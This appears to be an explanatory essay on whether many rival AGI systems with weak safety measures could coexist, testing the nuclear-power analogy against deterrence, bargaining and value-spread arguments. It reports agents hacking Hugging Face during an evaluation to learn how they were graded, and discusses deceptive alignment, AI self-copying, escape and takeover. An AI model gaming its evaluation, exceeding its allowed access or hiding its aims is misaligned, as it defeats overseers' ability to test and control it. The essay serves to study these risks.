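# Could many rival AGI systems with few safety measures coexist peacefully? The comparison with nuclear power

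## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Several companies are trying to build one. If more than one succeeds, there will be rival AGIs with different purposes, some of which may have been built with very little safety work. People who think about AI risk disagree sharply about what would happen then. Many expect catastrophe. Others expect the rivals to restrain one another, and still others expect something like the history of nuclear power, with rare grave accidents but no threat to humanity as a whole.

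An online exchange from March 2023 contains a short statement of the nuclear comparison. Karl von Wendt, who explains AI safety to general readers, was commenting passage by passage on an interview that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just given to the podcaster Lex Fridman. He asked whether Altman really believed in a stable world of many competing AGIs, some with only minimal safety, where everything turns out fine. He found that either very naive or somewhat dishonest. Humans are all about equally intelligent, he wrote, and still struggle to build stable societies. The only stable outcome he could picture was a single all-powerful AGI in charge, though he allowed that his imagination might be at fault.

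A commenter who expected most AGIs to remain fairly narrow for a long time answered with a "weak guess" that AGI would be comparable to nuclear power. In this view, most systems would coexist peacefully, with an occasional disaster like Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. Few if any events would threaten everyone, and misuse would mostly mean disinformation and financial fraud. The commenter offered this in a few hedged sentences rather than as a worked-out theory, but the idea is natural and specific enough to test.

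### What Altman had said

Altman had already spoken in favour of several AGIs in January 2023. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he told the journalist Connie Loizos that he hoped for several so that the world would have multiple viewpoints and nobody would "get too powerful". When Loizos brought up Anthropic, a rival company, he replied that "multiple AGIs in the world I think is better than one". He called competition good "at least until we get to AGI", but did not explain what should happen after that. He said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". He also wanted laws on what an AGI may never do, with users free to choose their own settings within those limits.

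One of Altman's answers that day fits poorly with the reactor comparison. When an audience member asked about safety in other fields, such as self-driving cars, he said that decades of experience with safety engineering would carry over, imperfectly, to narrow AI products. He considered AGI safety "really different" because the stakes are very high and irreversible situations are easy to imagine.

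Altman added the point about weak safeguards in the March interview. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he expected many AGIs that differ in design and focus, and said, "I think that's good". He was also certain that capable open-source language models with few or no safety controls would soon appear, and he expected competitors to take shortcuts that OpenAI would refuse to take. Later, when the two discussed why Soviet central planning failed, Fridman wondered about using a perfect superintelligent AGI as the planner. Altman asked whether that would beat a hundred or a thousand such AGIs "in a liberal democratic system". He left the question open, since one system might contain a similar contest of ideas.

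Von Wendt's question combines many AGIs with minimal safety, two things that Altman had treated separately. Altman welcomed a world of many AGIs. He also predicted uncontrolled models, but as a danger that called for regulation and for better AI to detect their effects. Von Wendt's scenario is therefore harsher than the one Altman defended, and it could go badly without proving Altman wrong about the milder one.

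### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, and adds that such a system would be highly autonomous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a higher threshold and plans for systems that match the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

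In a multipolar world, several AI systems or developers have comparable power and none dominates. In a unipolar world, one system or its owner dominates all the others. Altman hoped for a multipolar world, while von Wendt could only imagine a unipolar one lasting.

Minimal safety measures are the testing and safeguards that a developer adopts for its own commercial reasons, without needing anyone else's approval. These may range from almost no testing to a good deal of it at a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity.

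An isolated accident is a failure whose harm, even if grave, is limited enough in place and time that society can recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The nuclear comparison assumes that AI will cause isolated accidents but never an existential catastrophe. One way this assumption could fail is through a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event disables many systems or safeguards at once. More hopefully, an early accident might serve as a warning shot, which is an accident that society survives but finds alarming enough to change policy.

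Rival leading systems already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve current language systems from twelve different developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Casper and colleagues estimated that by July 2026, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, trailed the most capable systems by only 3 to 12 months. Supervision is also already light. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as "largely voluntary", although twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and a few governments had begun to write some of these practices into law.

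### Accident, misuse and pressure

For years, writers on AI policy sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person deliberately uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out what they called structural risks, where the situation people are in, above all competition, can lead to harm even if nobody wants it.

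In the main example, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

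Under a stricter test from Shah and colleagues, harm is structural if correcting any single person or AI system would not have been enough to prevent it. The Uber crash is then a mixed case. One engineer could have saved a life by leaving the brake on, but the pressure explains why an engineer would be tempted to turn it off, and why the next team might be too.

Shah and colleagues also divide what most people would call accidents into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the system does not know that its action will do harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a line that it does not know needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, for example by giving persuasive answers that it has the information to recognise as false. (They use "know" very broadly, without implying that the system is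 conscious.) They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to keep severe harm from mistakes rare, and they consider severe harm from misuse or misalignment significantly more likely. This narrows the nuclear comparison, because a reactor can malfunction but has no goals to pursue against its operators. We can therefore learn something about AI mistakes from reactor history, but much less about misaligned AI.

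These categories overlap. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligence between accident and misuse, because nobody wanted the harm but somebody should have prevented it. Rohin Shah replies that calling something an accident doesn't rule out blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. A developer that releases an AGI after minimal testing because a competitor is about to release one would fit all of these descriptions except deliberate misuse.

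### Peace among systems, safety for people

Von Wendt asked whether all would go well, which is two questions. Will the AI systems and the people who direct them be at peace with each other? And will people be safe among them?

Peace among AI systems does not guarantee safety. Suppose five power companies share a grid, and each hands its planning to an AI system from a different developer, with orders to cut costs. Each system trims its company's spare generating capacity a little, because the others are doing so and a company that keeps more will lose customers. No system attacks, deceives or sabotages another. In a hard winter, the grid has too little spare capacity, and the heating fails across the region. Correcting one of the five systems would have helped only slightly, so this is structural harm by the strict test.

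Systems can also be in conflict with each other without doing people much harm. Spam filters and the programs that write spam are in permanent conflict, but most people suffer little worse than a cluttered inbox.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also supports this separation. It argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it, whereas discussions of losing control usually imagine a misaligned AI taking over. If the paper is right, a balance among rival AIs could prevent any one of them from taking over and still leave neither humans nor AIs in control.

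The 2023 commenter answered both questions together. The claim that the systems would "peacefully coexist" is about relations among them, while the claim about an occasional Chernobyl is about what happens to people, so each needs its own evidence.

### Reactors, bombs and a test for comparisons

Nuclear technology has two histories that might provide this evidence. The history of reactors is mostly about accidents, and it cannot show whether rival AGIs would keep the peace, because reactors do not compete for territory or attack one another. The much less reassuring history of nuclear weapons is a closer precedent, since it covers deliberate use and deterrence, in which each state holds back because it expects retaliation.

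Scholars have written far more about the weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it, beginning with the discovery of fission in 1938
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
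- international institutions and agreements, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as the favourite model
- domestic safety regulation, where nuclear power appears alongside aviation, medicines and finance

Only the last of these is mainly about the kind of accident the commenter had in mind. Hatz describes this category as relatively new and optimistic, because people writing in it tend to think that AI regulators can adapt methods that already work elsewhere. Since their optimism is about regulation, it offers little reassurance about a world without it.

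The same review lists the usual objections to comparing the two technologies. AI is software, while nuclear material is physical. AI also develops faster and is harder for outsiders to monitor, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments led early nuclear work. No event has created agreement about AI's dangers as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Hatz replies that the technologies don't have to be closely alike for a comparison to be useful. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

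The defence is a good one, but it does not cover the commenter's guess that AI accidents will stay as limited as reactor accidents, because that guess is a forecast. Basing the forecast on nuclear power requires AI to share whatever kept reactor accidents limited, though the two technologies can differ in every other respect.

We can test a historical comparison by finding what caused the old outcome and asking whether the same cause is present in AI. One of the studies that Hatz reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, does this for treaties. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty did relatively well because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers had become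 vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. They find no comparable understanding among the leading AI powers and judge a similar agreement unlikely until one develops, which is a less hopeful conclusion than the nuclear treaty's success alone would suggest.

The test is weakest at its first step. Nobody can rerun history for comparison, as Hatz notes, and nuclear technology is a single case. We therefore can't count how many more accidents there would have been over the last seventy years without reactor licensing.

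Rival explanations can still be informative. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did not grow into global catastrophes. One possible reason is physical, since a reactor is a large machine in one place and cannot copy itself. AI software can be copied, and developers cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, so on this explanation the nuclear precedent is much less reassuring about AI. Another possible reason is that regulators forced operators to prepare for failure. In that case the reactor record is evidence against relying on minimal safety measures, because a developer that takes only those has no regulator forcing it to prepare.

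## The case that AI accidents will stay isolated, as reactor accidents have

Other writers have defended parts of the 2023 commenter's view at greater length, and the best arguments fit together into a chain:

1. Most AI systems will stay specialised for a long time, and superintelligence is far off.
2. Harming all of humanity takes physical means and time as well as intelligence.
3. Early attempts will therefore probably fail, and people will notice.
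4. People will use the time this gives them to build defences, and the defences will keep up with the AI systems.

None of these writers defends the whole argument in exactly this form. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for the claim about defences. It treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

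The argument also depends most on the claim about defences. The other three mostly describe things that would delay a catastrophe, which would still come if AI systems kept improving and the defences did not. The argument fails without the defences, but it could hold without specialised AI if the defences also worked against general systems.

### Specialised systems and slow progress

The commenter did not expect superintelligence to emerge from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. They did expect powerful AGIs within the decade, but thought these would be quite narrow, though useful and disruptive. In their view, a system able to outthink all of humanity and improve itself would need hardware that would look alien today. They guessed this was one to two hundred years away.

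Someone in the same exchange expected it in ten to thirty years. They agreed that language models lacked lasting memory and could not work through arbitrarily long problems, but saw these as engineering obstacles, which are usually overcome with time. They also thought that a system a few times as capable as a person would be dangerous enough, even without exotic hardware, if it could copy itself and the copies could coordinate.

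Progress since 2023 has not supported the commenter's timetable of one or two centuries. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that slow-changing organisations will limit AI's effects, but they report rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on it, and if it happened, the commenter's timetable would be very hard to believe.

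A defender of this view can still argue that AI is narrow in a different way. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These were first results, though, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

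AI abilities are still uneven, but that protects people only if AI is weak in the dangerous areas. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a GPT-3-era blog essay on AI risk, makes this point in defining AGI. A system can be dangerous without being able to write poetry or make bagels, as long as it has the abilities that matter in a contest over resources. AI has turned out to be strong in cybersecurity. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they underplayed how uneven AI is and so underestimated how fast it could improve there.

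### Means, time and the two targets

Some arguments for catastrophe hold that an AGI will be hostile by default because very few of all possible AGIs would have goals compatible with human survival. In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym answered with a "bullseye framework". The physicist pointed out that developers build and select an AGI to behave acceptably, rather than drawing one at random, and would soon abandon one that screamed profanities at everyone.

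There is also a second target to hit, because a system that is to destroy humanity must be able to do it as well as want to. Every human being is a general intelligence, and none of the eight billion could manage it. The two questions give four outcomes:

| | Cannot defeat humanity | Can defeat humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | A flawed tool, which may still do harm by accident or in the wrong hands | A powerful and friendly helper |
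| **Wants to** | A failed attack that serves as a warning shot | Extinction or enslavement |

These outcomes are not equally likely. Motives may also depend on abilities, since a weak system might behave well because it can tell that it would lose. The physicist describes AI development as a race to make AI's goals safe before its abilities become sufficient, and expects AI to stay in the left-hand column for a very long time.

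One reason to expect AI accidents to stay isolated is that an AGI will probably have flaws, since all complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws. Developers will fix the flaws that hurt its performance and leave others alone. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never harmed his chess, and an AGI could likewise be excellent at its work but badly deluded about how to take over the world.

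The other reason is the physicist's belief that any plan for world domination would contain steps that an AI could not calculate exactly and would have to test by experiment. In the physicist's own field, for example, solving the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for even a few atoms would need more bits of memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and check them by experiment. Experiments take time, sometimes fail and may attract attention.

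Nintil also argues that hardware would limit an AGI's ability to copy itself. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory to load, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. An AGI would presumably be larger, so it could only run useful copies of itself in big data centres. If the few companies that own most of these keep intruders out, an escaped system would have almost nowhere to run its copies.

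People who reviewed the essay before publication were less sure. One thought that spreading a computation across many machines was more feasible than the essay assumed, and that an AI could seize much of a data centre's capacity without the owner noticing. Others pointed to methods for shrinking models. The blogger accepted that the argument might be wrong if models could run on poorly protected servers. Open-weight models weaken the argument further, because many people now run capable systems on their own hardware, so a copy can run without breaking in anywhere.

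The same essay also contains the best objection to relying on physical limits. It sets aside the more fantastic dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and asks whether speed, memory and good planning would be dangerous on their own. Its example is a version of Google whose employees communicate by telepathy, remember whatever they like and think a hundred times faster than normal. The essay concludes that such a company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

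The physicist argues that an AI would not have time to use its greater intelligence against humans, who hold all the resources at the start and can delete it at any moment before it openly rebels. The smarter side tends to win a long contest, but it can lose a short one to a stronger opponent, as Einstein would lose a cage fight to a gorilla.

I find this convincing for a single system that starts with nothing, but not for one that people already use to run power grids and warehouses. The physical obstacles shrink as people hand over more control, even if the AI's own abilities grow slowly. One reader of the physicist's essay thought that a long power outage alone could kill more than a tenth of the population.

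### Failures that people notice

Early failures will give useful warning only if some dangerous system acts too soon. That system would have to be able to form a plan against people but unable to see that the plan would fail. Another reader doubted that many systems would fit that description. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that rebel, so even an early system might know that a premature attempt is a mistake.

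The incidents of 2026 offer limited encouragement that AI accidents will stay isolated. In the best known, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during one of the company's evaluations and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as support for their view that AI risks grow continuously, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

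But those agents had a small, immediate aim and little to gain from patience. A system with a larger aim might do better by appearing to share its makers' goals only until it has more power or is no longer being tested. This problem is called deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, since developers already test for it, can examine a model's internals, and can use better AI to detect it. Many AI safety researchers instead expect detection to get harder as more capable agents learn to reason in ways that humans cannot follow. The Hugging Face incident cannot settle this, because it involved only agents that people caught.

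Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that most dangerous systems would fail long before they were used for anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that organisations only give a system consequential work after it has proved reliable in less critical tasks, so one that takes orders too literally would never be given any.

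This filter screens systems that someone is considering for a job. The OpenAI agents were still being evaluated when they attacked a real company, so the test itself was the hazard. Kapoor and Narayanan now say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. The filter may still keep a bad system out of a hospital or a bank, but it needs a securely sealed test environment.

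### Slow institutions and strong defences

The claim about defences has outlasted the commenter's timeline because it never depended on AI being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the changes that people and organisations must make before the products have much effect. The last stage is usually slow. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had done little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

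Safety concerns also slow development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. After OpenAI released GPT-5, they gave a similar warning in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that readers who had been nudged towards their view by disappointment with the model might not have understood that view. By the same reasoning, a surprisingly strong model would not refute it.

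They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. One of their examples is reactor control, where tightly limited automatic tools handle the parts that are too fast for humans, while people stay in charge of the whole. They want similar limits for AI, including monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the cybersecurity rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires.

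Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with people who rely mainly on alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match what its makers and users intend. They put more trust in resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into giving away a password. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to an AI whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the AI to refuse will not help much. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a human or an AI wrote the message, even if the AI is misaligned.

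Nintil started out more worried but reached a similar conclusion. The essay argues that the odds in a conflict between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that strengthening the world may be easier than perfecting the AI. It adds that alignment without resilience could create undesirable imbalances of power. That seems right, since a perfectly obedient AGI would still give whoever controls it power over everyone else.

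Narayanan and Kapoor use the nuclear comparison more narrowly than the commenter did, to ask whether countries would race each other to neglect safety. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no such race in nuclear power, because a country with unsafe reactors suffers most of the harm itself. They call nuclear power the right analogy for accidents with ordinary AI applications, and leave military AI out of their analysis.

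This reasoning assumes that AI accidents are mostly local, which the commenter needed to show. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions, such as an agent that controlled almost every consumer device and could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They also discuss an agent escaping and copying itself, which they class as a speculative risk. Their answer to the first danger is to decentralise, so that no single company or system matters that much. They would even promote competition and open models, though they admit this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They favour something like Altman's world of many systems because they think it would be less fragile.

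### Whether the defences will arrive in time

A critical essay, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that slow early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial reply: they never claimed to see that far ahead. Their 2025 essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they do not know what comes after it. They expect people to be in a better position to prepare once they reach that world. Their argument therefore does not cover the period that matters most to someone worried about existential catastrophe.

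A more immediate difficulty is that AI may spread quickly within the AI companies themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and they expected its role there to grow gradually. But AI can spread unusually easily at these companies, because the work is already on computers and the staff know the tools. Most hospitals and law firms will take far longer to adopt it. AI research also produces the next AI system, so the slow stage of adoption may be shortest where speed matters most.

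Slow institutions can also hurt defenders. A hospital that needs eight years to start using AI in its wards may need just as long to replace old software that an AI agent can break into, and attackers don't have to wait for the hospital to approve a purchase. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI tends to favour defenders in cybersecurity, since they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first. By September 2026, they thought it plausible that more capable agents would shift the balance toward attackers, and called for urgent action.

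Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They keep their central view, which is that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they describe resilience as the most neglected part today. If they are right, most of the defences their whole argument depends on are not yet in place.

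The Hugging Face incident shows that such a plan can fail even when the technical means exist. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, known methods of control would have prevented it, but OpenAI lacked adequate protections. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they expected market forces to give companies enough reason to prevent accidents in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. They now want the law to make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how these companies govern themselves. Their case for isolated accidents allows for very capable AI, but it now depends on developers taking more than minimal safety measures.

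## The case that rival AI systems will keep one another in check

Even where developers are careless, their AI systems will have to take one another into account. An AGI that tried to take control would face rivals of about the same power, most of which would be worse off if it succeeded. This argument doesn't assume that AI is narrow or slow to improve, or that every system is safe, so it could hold even if the comparison with nuclear power fails.

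The argument has three versions. Rival systems may leave each other alone because each expects the others to retaliate if attacked. They may settle their disputes because a deal would leave them better off than a fight. Or, if there are enough systems, some may share human values and protect people from the rest.

### Deterrence among AIs and among states

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025), the investor Albert Wenger argues against a Manhattan Project for artificial superintelligence (ASI) and relies on fear to keep rival systems in check. He traces nuclear peace to the leak of the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, because a nuclear attack became suicidal once two powers had the bomb. By the same logic, a superintelligence with many rivals would expect them to destroy it if it tried to dominate.

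The title refers to the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations stay silent because a more advanced one might notice and destroy them. Wenger thinks that even misaligned systems might behave like this, gathering enough resources for their own projects but not enough to attract attention.

But AIs that hide from each other also hide from us, so we couldn't tell a system that had settled for little from one that was quietly growing. And humanity can't hide its cities and power stations. Wenger admits that the superintelligences might gang up on humanity, and finds the prospect of a stable balance only "somewhat reassuring".

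In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a more detailed proposal, in which governments make the threats. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argued that major powers would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of it or use it to develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Other states would threaten to sabotage the project, beginning with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, none should try to build superintelligence.

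Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a dangerous AI project before anyone finishes it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. MAIM is meant to keep states from racing to superintelligence, so it would not help in a world that already has several rival superintelligences.

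Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. Hendrycks has suggested setting the threshold at thousands of AIs carrying out AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the dangers of superintelligence, objects that each new model automates a little more of the researchers' work, so there may be no moment when a rival can plainly say that the threshold has been crossed. Under the proposal, states would address this by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

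Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that it is close to superintelligence and start sabotaging its data centres, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough, since better algorithms leave fewer visible traces than new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts.

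Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers protect their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A missile strike could bring terrible retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer even a cyberattack with nuclear weapons if the damage was great enough.

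Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to intervene. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact red line, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though no one knows exactly how the United States would respond.

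That makes a fair case for managed deterrence over an unmanaged race. It is less persuasive as a reason to expect peace, because everyone would notice the attack in the grid example, while the critics mainly worry about progress that outsiders can't see. The more stable versions of MAIM also depend on inspections and regular talks between governments, which go well beyond minimal safety measures.

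### Why a deal can beat a fight

Even rivals that don't fear destruction have a reason to avoid war, because fighting uses up things that both sides want. Fearon developed this argument for states in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), and the same reasoning can apply to AIs.

Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth an average of 40 to each of them, which is half of 100, minus the 10 lost. Both would do better with any peaceful split between 40:60 and 60:40, so they should be able to agree on one. This set of splits is called the bargaining range.

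More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the damage war would do to A and B, as fractions of the prize's value. If a deal gives A a share between p − a and p + b, both sides do better than they would by fighting. This range is a + b wide, so the more destructive the war, the more room there is for a deal.

The result depends on three assumptions. The two sides must be able to divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other with something else. They must know that there is a true probability that each side would win, even if their estimates of it differ. And each side must value a guaranteed half of the stakes at least as much as an even chance of winning everything. Fearon considers this last assumption reasonable for political leaders, who usually want to keep what they have. It may be less reasonable for an AI, because half would be worth little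 to a system whose goal requires control of nearly everything, and such a system might prefer the gamble.

### Why deals fail

Overconfidence can eliminate the bargaining range. If both AIs believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each expects 50 from a war, and only an equal split would satisfy them both. If both are more confident than that, no split will. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but both have reason to exaggerate their strength, and an AI that proves it has an advantage may lose that advantage by doing so.

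Fearon finds an example in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew much more about the strengths and weaknesses of both sides, but they couldn't have convinced the Russians without revealing how they planned to win. An AI counting on a flaw in its rival's software would be in the same position, because the rival could repair the flaw as soon as it heard of it.

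In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects misjudgements of this kind to be unusually common between AIs and people. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores. AIs and humans have never fought a war that either side could learn from, and people may be slow to believe that a machine they think of as a tool could fight at all. Two AIs might judge each other better, especially if they had similar designs, but they would also have no past wars between them to learn from.

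Deals can also fail when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose the two AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war now, but both know that one of them will soon have an 80% chance. The weaker AI could then expect only 10 from a war (a 20% chance of winning 100, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting), so the stronger one could push its share down to about 10. If the weaker AI fights now, it can expect 40. The rising AI would like to promise not to use its future strength, but if nothing can hold it to that promise, its rival does better to attack at once.

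Fearon stresses that the weaker side fears the peace it would have to accept, not necessarily a later attack. An early war can be the rational choice for one side even if neither is mistaken or unusually aggressive.

The rising AI could try to prevent war by giving its rival more today. Fearon's full model includes such transfers and shows when they fail. Suppose the two AIs divide 100 every year. If they fight, each side loses 10 once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. If each year's income counts for 90% as much as the previous year's, peace is worth at most about 271 to the rival, even if it gets the whole 100 in the first year. Fighting immediately is worth 490. If each year counts for only 60% as much as the one before, peace can be worth up to 124 and war only 115, so a large enough transfer would work. The transfer fails for patient AIs because most of what they care about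 comes after the balance of power has shifted.

Power could shift between AIs whenever one developer released a much better model. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps, such as those AI might make by improving itself, because rivals can keep adjusting a bargain if the balance of power shifts slowly. Some compromises between AIs and people would also change the balance. An AI would give up power over its own future by agreeing to an off switch, as people would by agreeing to let the AI improve itself.

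A rising state can sometimes avoid war by sharing the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when one of them gained territory and let the others make gains too. A rising AI might similarly share computing power or technical improvements. Goldstein would also limit how fast AI capabilities can grow and prevent AIs from improving AIs. A developer with minimal safety measures would have little reason to accept either limit unless its rivals did too, since it would fall behind.

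If a war did start, people's safety would depend on whether the fighting stayed limited. Human enemies have often stopped at boundaries that both sides recognised, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no civilians or territory, so people could not protect their cities by threatening something comparable in return. Many data centres may also be inside those cities. Two AIs could spare each other's most valuable hardware, and consider the war limited, but still do enormous harm to the people living around it.

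### If one AGI in ten is aligned

The bargaining argument concerns peace among AIs, while the argument from the spread of values directly concerns human survival. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, but if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. They tentatively prefer the world with many systems.

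With 20 independent systems, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. The chance of at least one aligned system is therefore about 88%, far better than 10%. But these numbers answer different questions, because the single winner would control everything and the lone ally would have a twentieth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that people's survival would require a "critical mass" of aligned systems. How large that has to be makes an enormous difference:

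| Aligned systems needed, out of 20 | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

A world of many systems is slightly safer than a world with one ruler if four allies are enough, but less safe if five are needed, even though five is only a quarter of the total.

A single aligned system might protect people if its main job were to warn them about what the other 19 were planning. But people would have to know which warning to trust, and if they could reliably tell the aligned system from the others, they probably wouldn't have released the others. The aligned system could also help if major decisions needed every system's consent. In an open fight it would be badly outnumbered, unless it found partners among the misaligned systems, whose goals would differ from one another's as well as from ours. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare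 this to small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions.

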